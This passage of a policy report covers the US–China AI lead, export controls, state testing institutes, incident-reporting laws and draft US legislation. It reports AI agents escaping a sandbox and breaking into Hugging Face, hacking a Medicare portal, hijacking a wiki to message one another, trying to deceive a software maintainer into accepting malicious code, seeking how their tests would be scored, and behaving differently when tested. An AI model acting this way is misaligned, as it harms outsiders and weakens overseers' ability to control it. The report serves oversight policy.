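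How far behind a model appears can depend a good deal on the field tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks and about eight months behind in CAISI's broader comparison. Kimi K3, by contrast, was close to the frontier on Epoch's general index but did worse on cyber. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks when AISI and CAISI tested it together. CAISI cautions that its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

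Public tests probably make the models that are behind look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, and Epoch finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But the post also mentions that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

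Another problem is that outsiders can compare only the models they can use. American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true lead may be longer than published estimates. Chinese companies and both countries' armed forces may have unreleased models too.

Finally, the figures show how long Chinese developers took to match earlier American models, while a government needs to know how long they would take to match today's. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Kimi K3 comparison was also made before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

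Most of the estimates fall between four and eight months. A cautious government would plan with the lower figure and check whether its decision would change with the higher one.

### What a rule would cost

Suppose the United States has a lead of 120 days and China's pace stays the same whatever American companies do. A new U.S. law that stopped all training for 30 days would shorten the lead by a quarter, or about 1.2 points on Epoch's index at the recent rate of 14 points a year. That is well within the uncertainty in a single model's score. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

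Other rules would cost more or less than this:

| Rule | Research time lost in a year | Share of a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day test before each release, while training continues | None | 0% |
| 5% of research compute moved to safety work | Up to 18 days | 15% |
| One 30-day halt in training | 30 days | 25% |
| A 30-day halt for each of three new models | 90 days | 75% |

The second row assumes that progress slows in proportion to the compute taken away. It would probably slow by less, because a company would cut its least useful experiments first.

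A single halt would leave the United States 90 days ahead, so the claim that the country would lose the race is wrong on these numbers. The claim is much stronger against the last rule, which would use up the whole lead in 16 months if companies repeated the halts every year. With a lead of eight months, one halt would use up about 12% of it, and repeated halts would take more than two and a half years to use up all of it. A legislator who hears that a rule will eliminate the country's lead should therefore ask whether the delay happens once or with every model.

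The test before release takes no time away from research because the developer can keep training the next model while evaluators examine the finished one. It does cost money, because customers wait a month for the new model and some may go to a foreign competitor, though most will keep paying for the old model in the meantime. Lost revenue could eventually mean fewer chips and slower research, but the extra sales delayed by a month are small compared with a large developer's budget.

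Testing before release may even protect the lead slightly. Chinese developers cannot begin to distil an American model until they can query it, so a later release delays copying as well as sales.

This rule, however, does nothing about dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise, before any release test could have stopped them. To cover such cases, a government would have to regulate training and internal use, where delays do slow research. It can limit the slowdown by stopping only the dangerous activity, such as exercises in which agents have internet access, and letting other work continue.

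The tests are cheap to run. According to AISI, each attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 at advertised prices, so ten attempts cost about $850. Paying experts to build the simulations and interpret the results costs more, but frontier developers can easily afford it.

### The companies' own pauses

American companies supplied some rough evidence in 2026, when they stopped parts of their work after agents escaped from tests. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

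In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show that two companies in fierce competition thought they could stop some training for weeks without losing too much ground. Despite the August pause, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This weakens the argument that any interruption is ruinous.

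We can learn much less from the pauses about how much ground the companies lost. Two weeks of progress is worth about half a point on Epoch's index, too little to detect. OpenAI's August pause covered only training aimed at deployment, so researchers could carry on with other work. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by stopping alone. And each company chose what to stop and when, while a legal halt might come at a worse moment.

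The shelved model is even weaker evidence. OpenAI gave up sales, but it kept the model and could keep learning from it. Any gain for Chinese developers would appear only months later and would be hard to separate from the effects of new chips and methods. A government could learn more by asking the companies for their records, which would show how many days the next training run was delayed and whether customers left.

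### Export controls as a way to lengthen the lead

A government can also try to lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. The United States has used export controls for this since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Limiting production matters because a country that cannot buy chips will try to make its own, which requires highly specialised machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised the rules for chips and chipmaking equipment, and added to the rules that extend American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

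A company that wants to export a controlled chip has to check the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a control, the company must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse, grant or grant with conditions. Until November 2026, exporters needed licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and for sales anywhere to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

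A licence can also allow limited trade. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200.

These rules left a gap, because a Chinese company could still rent time on American chips in a data centre outside China, such as in Malaysia, without any chip crossing the Chinese border. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of chip power. That is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

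The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work. A Chinese company might therefore rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected centres. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, but it could still run finished models or many small experiments.

The rule depends on data centres knowing their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should obtain records of a data centre's checks on who owns or controls its customers. If the centre refuses to supply them, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm Katten. Chips already installed can also need a new authorisation if the data centre later takes on Chinese customers above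 the limit. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule does not affect computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

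Access to models is less strictly controlled. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No administration enforced that rule, and the November rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American companies still have commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret. But someone who steals or copies a model benefits from a great deal of compute without needing the chips used to train it.

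Congress may tighten the controls further. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Supporters could try to attach these provisions to the annual defence bill. Allied cooperation may matter most, because an American ban on selling a machine to China fails if China can buy the machine from another country.

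### How well the controls have worked

Enforcement has been patchy. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In November 2026 Bessent still complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the new rule to reports that Commerce had ignored smuggling. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

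Other governments can make smuggling harder. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help inspectors find missing chips.

Chip controls do not prevent distillation. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in cyber tests. This would make sense if the American models Kimi K3 learned from refused to give advanced hacking help, since a model learns little about hacking from refusals. The evidence is indirect, and Moonshot may have spent less effort on cyber skills. If distillation is important, the United States could protect its lead better by having developers watch for accounts that collect answers in bulk than by restricting a few more chips.

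Chinese developers have also done well with relatively little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released almost six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, although it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. A follower can often reach a given level with less compute because others have already shown which methods work. A model's score does not reflect the advantages of having more chips for running experiments and serving users.

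It is hard to tell whether the controls have lengthened the lead, and measurements of it have moved in opposite directions. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks narrowed, from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in 2026. Epoch found that the gap between open and closed models grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Neither trend proves much about the controls, because Chinese developers might well have been closer with unlimited access to American chips, and nobody can observe how fast they would have moved.

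### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

The safety argument for export controls is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country that is four months ahead can't delay much without losing its lead, but one that is twelve months ahead could halt training for three months and still be nine months ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a larger lead lets the front-runner take more care without losing.

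A lead can also improve safety without slowing anyone down. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a period of preparation, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. They need this time because software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In October 2026, Epoch found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

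Opponents reply that companies may use the extra time to go faster. The export rules don't prevent this. Bessent, for one, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that fully accepts this argument will always have a reason to keep the lead instead of using it to slow down for safety.

A legislature could set a rule in advance that ties safety duties to the size of the lead. For instance, it could let regulators require delays of up to a quarter of the measured lead, or 30 days for a 120-day lead and 60 days for a 240-day lead. Estimates of the lead are too noisy for frequent adjustments, so a yearly review using several measures would be more sensible. Without such a rule, a longer lead gives companies more time for safety work but no new reason to do it.

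Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own supply, and added that they were "probably many years behind". The small number of orders is consistent with the objection, but it doesn't show that American controls caused the effort, since a government worried about dependence might want domestic chips anyway. Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in selling more chips, said in January 2025 that the planned controls risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

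Strict limits on chip exports to China give the United States an advantage in the next few years but may reduce it later by increasing demand for Chinese replacements. Controls on chipmaking equipment slow the development of those replacements, so the two kinds of control work better together. If China still manages to make competitive chips, the United States will lose both its advantage and the threat of withholding supplies. The warning signs would be large Chinese training runs on domestic chips and a continued lack of interest in the American chips that China may legally buy.

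The last objection is that controls make safety talks harder. The evidence in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* is mixed. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump three days after BIS issued the new rule. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and didn't mention chips. The two governments have also agreed in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but its scope is still unclear.

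The controls evidently did not stop the two sides from talking, though they may have made China less willing to agree to anything specific. Concern for relations with China may also have weakened enforcement of the controls. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

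## Finding out what developers are building and what has gone wrong

Published estimates of a country's lead in AI leave out unreleased models, so its government needs its own information about what companies have built and what went wrong during development. Without it, the government can't judge whether a safety rule is too strict or too weak, or whether companies are obeying the rule. Its diplomats would also struggle to ask a rival country to limit a danger they can't describe.

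Developers publish a good deal, but they choose what to publish and when. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, almost everything the public knew came from OpenAI, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. Governments can also get information from testing institutes, compulsory incident reports, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### State testing institutes

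Britain's AISI is part of the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

Neither institute has a statutory right to inspect a developer's models, so both depend on agreements with the companies. Their access can still go well beyond what a customer gets. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July 2026, explains that AISI, as a "trusted testing partner", can switch off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous requests. AISI can then measure what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed the filters.

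Once the institute has access, researchers give the model a task, such as finding protected data on a simulated network. The model runs inside virtual machines that separate it from the institute's other systems. Researchers repeat the task many times because the model may act differently on each attempt. They then review the transcripts with scanning software and by hand. If the test has affected outsiders, the institute tells them before it publishes its findings.

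In the July test, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
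|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs therefore went wrong, but this rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions were part of one chain of activity in which later agents reused material left by an earlier one. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without a specific instruction to deceive.

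The institute's precautions had not kept up with the models' abilities. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not flag it until 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A government that requires companies to report such incidents should require the same of its own testers. AISI did disclose this one, and plans an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

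A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it is tested. AISI could not establish when the agent recognised that its actions affected the real world, or how far it treated the task as fiction. A model that mistakes real people for part of a test may do harm that it would otherwise avoid. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in ordinary use, in which case the institute will declare it safer than it is. Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning mentions being tested and, if the developer cooperates, compare test results with records of how the same model behaves with customers.

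Developers can also reduce voluntary access without announcing it. They may hand over a model only days before release, leave its safety filters on during testing, or ask the institute not to publish. Warning signs are shorter testing periods from one model to the next and a company's disappearance from the institute's reports. Staff shortages at the institute look similar from outside, because they also mean that models are released before the tests are finished. Experienced testers are hard to keep because companies can pay far more than a civil service. Reduced access and staff shortages need different remedies, so an institute should publish how long it had with each model and how many of its posts are vacant.

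### What developers must report

Tests find only the problems that testers thought to look for. Incident reports can reveal others because they cover what has happened, including inside companies. Three sets of rules now require these reports.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models, to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to meet this and other safety duties, which are legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among its signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

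California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
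| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What counts | Serious incidents, including disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | Deaths or injuries from misused model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model | Nearly the same as in California |
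| Normal deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If life is in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In force | Commission can enforce the Act since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The two American laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception counts only if it is used against the developer's controls, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises the same categories for SB 53. A break-in that harms nobody will usually fall outside both laws.

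The EU code also covers less severe incidents. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The reporting period starts at different points in New York and California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts it when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. California starts it when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute's text in the legal database CounselStack. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself, which would be much stricter, but that wording is not in the law.

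New York's report is due quickly but contains little detail: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Later amendments are optional. Reports under the EU code must give the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) explains that the code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A sensible law would require a short report within three days and a full analysis later.

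Both states keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Companies will probably be more candid if competitors can't read their reports, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the authorities act on them. Large developers must also send New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some regular information about unreleased models, whereas incident reports come only after something has gone wrong.

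### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after failing to retrieve some data for its research. The agent read both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

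Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company told the government on 10 September. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the break-in happened on 18 July, but the government documents place it in June.

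If each set of rules had covered the incident and OpenAI had become aware of it on 12 August, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Report due by | OpenAI's actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days late |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days late |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days late |
| EU code, 15 days for the least urgent incidents | 27 August | 14 days late |

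Any of these deadlines would have brought the report forward by at least two weeks. But probably neither American law would have required a report, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around an Australian website's controls, not OpenAI's. It is also doubtful that the EU's rules would have applied to an internal agent and a victim outside Europe. Reports under these laws go to authorities in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, and New York's act doesn't oblige the state to pass them on to a foreign government. If legislators want the victim to be told, they have to write that into the law.

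Reporting deadlines would not have shortened the longest delay either. OpenAI's email came 84 days after the break-in, and 55 of those days passed before the date by which the company is known to have recorded the breach. A law can address this delay by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. The EU code partly does this. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories must have processes for tracking and documenting relevant information, because evidence of an approaching incident is easily lost.

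The Australian government lost time as well. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Officials needed until 15 September to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only on 19 September. Information Age also found that a senior official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without the government's consent. A ministry may be as reluctant as a company to reveal an embarrassing incident. Governments therefore need one reporting address, staffed at all hours, and a rule on when the public must be told.

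It can also be hard to tell whether a report was late. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to message one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but refused to say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders need that date to tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. Authorities could publish the dates of each incident, its discovery and the filing of the report, even if they keep the rest secret. It would be another bad sign if reports repeatedly arrived only after newspapers had the story.

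### How the facts of the Hugging Face attack came out

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself and reported it to the police. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said the models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

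*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Anselm Küsters, describes how a single rogue agent had seemed possible until technical details presented at a security conference in early August pointed to a group of model instances sharing methods of attack. METR published an independent investigation at the end of August and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their exercise would be scored.

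OpenAI, its victim and outside reviewers established most of the facts fairly thoroughly. But METR could study the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI let it see the records. If Hugging Face had missed the attack and OpenAI had kept quiet, no government would have known there was anything to investigate.

It is also unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. Küsters argues that the AI Act probably did not, because it exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and that its developer therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act anyway, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Agents can do harm before release, so the law would be clearer if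 the duty to report depended on whether the model had affected outsiders.

### The European Commission's requests for information

A government with legal powers can demand information instead of waiting for companies to volunteer it. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

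One set of the European Commission's requests asked about the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models in use. The other set concerned copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives that figure for all the requests combined. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. The Commission is therefore using the size of the EU market to question developers that no American or British institute can compel to answer.

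The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' break-ins. It had first read the documents the companies published voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

The requests may be less binding than they sound. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, which are separate from those for models, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. For models, the Commission can demand any information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model. In extreme cases it can restrict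 a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

That threat is credible only if the Commission can run its own tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements. It will also need enough engineers to use them and to read replies from dozens of companies. In October it was still reviewing those replies. If the review lasts several model generations, the AI Office probably has too few staff.

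### Whistleblowers

Employees may know of an incident that their company has decided not to report, or see that a report leaves out the worst part. In the Medicare case, people at OpenAI knew of the breach for about four weeks before Australia did. An employee who told an authority during that time would have risked being fired and possibly losing valuable shares, so few people will speak up without legal protection.

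California's SB 53 added whistleblower protection, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. State officials can pass the employees' reports to the federal government, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who comes across an alarming log while working on something else may not qualify. New York's act has no whistleblower section, although any member of the public can report an incident to the new office. The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel.

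Even when the law protects employees who report an incident, their employer can often guess who reported it if only five people knew. Employees can also be mistaken or bear a grudge, so an authority needs the power to demand the employer's logs and check their claims. If staff take their concerns to journalists and the official channel receives no reports, they probably don't trust the channel or don't know it exists.

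### Intelligence on foreign programmes

None of these rules applies to a laboratory that works only inside a rival state. American officials can test Chinese models once they are public, but they depend on intelligence to learn about unreleased or military ones. Satellites can photograph data centres and their power supplies, and trade records and informants can reveal chip purchases. This evidence gives a fair idea of how much compute a country has, but much less idea of how well researchers use the chips, how carefully they test their models or what their leaders intend. An incident channel between the United States and China could provide a little of this missing information.

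Intelligence agencies have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated rivals' weapons programs. In the late 1950s, American agencies predicted that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States had decided to greatly expand its own missile force. Earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had thought that the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

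In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to pause, a state that overestimates the chance of its rival racing may race when it would do better to pause. At the higher level of risk, a state should pause if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. Suppose the true probability that the rival will pause is 90%, but alarmed analysts put it at 70%. The state races and can expect 42.9 points, compared with 45.9 if it had paused. The loss is small at first, but if the rival sees this and starts racing too, each state gets 24 points instead of the 50 it would get if both paused.

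Many of the people who pass on overestimates also benefit from them. Agencies and armed forces can use them to ask for money, and companies can use them to argue against safety rules. A government can protect itself by asking a second team to make the best case for a lower figure, and by checking each year's forecasts against the models the rival later released. If the forecasts keep turning out too high and the warnings stay the same, ministers should stop basing policy on them.

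## Writing binding duties for developers

Better information helps a government only if it can act on it. A government usually needs a law to make its own companies behave differently. The drafters have to decide which developers to cover, what to require of them, who will check compliance and what the penalties will be. Small differences in wording matter, because companies with billions of dollars at stake will pay good lawyers to find loopholes.

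The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, whose main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, and *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's entry in the legislative database LegiScan, both give 23 July as the date it was introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Obernolte introduced it in June, but the sponsors had only published a discussion draft by then.

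*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of revisions that would let stricter state laws survive, but she has not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. The incoming Democratic majorities have not decided how to handle AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some future committee leaders, wanting to protect their own jurisdictions, are lobbying against a special AI panel.

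A second bipartisan group (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) released the outline of a SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revisions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a limited emergency power, and Maloy promises "an outside set of eyes". The proposal has no bill number because its sponsors are still writing the text. Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different plan, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead model testing.

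### Whom to cover

Most laws on frontier models start with training compute. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and an inspector can check it against chip and electricity records. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 300 billion such parameters and 60 trillion tokens needs about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just over the line of 10²⁶ in the FRONTIER Act and in the laws of California and New York. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

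The FRONTIER Act also counts compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But the definition does not mention the compute used to train another company's model, so a developer that distils a rival's model may get frontier abilities while its own total stays low.

Better training methods weaken a compute threshold too. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a developer could match the model in the example after two years with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This restriction is strange because the bill also directs the Under Secretary to take efficiency gains into account. The European Commission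 can raise or lower its threshold.

Revenue thresholds spare small companies duties they can't afford. The June draft put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, says this would have covered firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The July bill replaced it with three tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

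| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds. A laboratory that spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it kept its models for internal use, it would only have to report incidents to the government, even though outsiders would know less about its models than about any other developer's. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends the tiers by saying they leave start-ups alone. A spending threshold alone would do that, since few start-ups spend $1 billion.

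Companies may also try to split themselves up. The bill adds together the figures for affiliates, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, omits a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well reject such an odd result, but the usual legal wording, "directly or indirectly", would remove the doubt.

Another approach is to cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, whatever it cost to train. This would tie the law more closely to the danger and would cover models that are cheap to train but good at hacking. But nobody knows whether the law applies to a model until someone has tested it, and a developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason to test badly.

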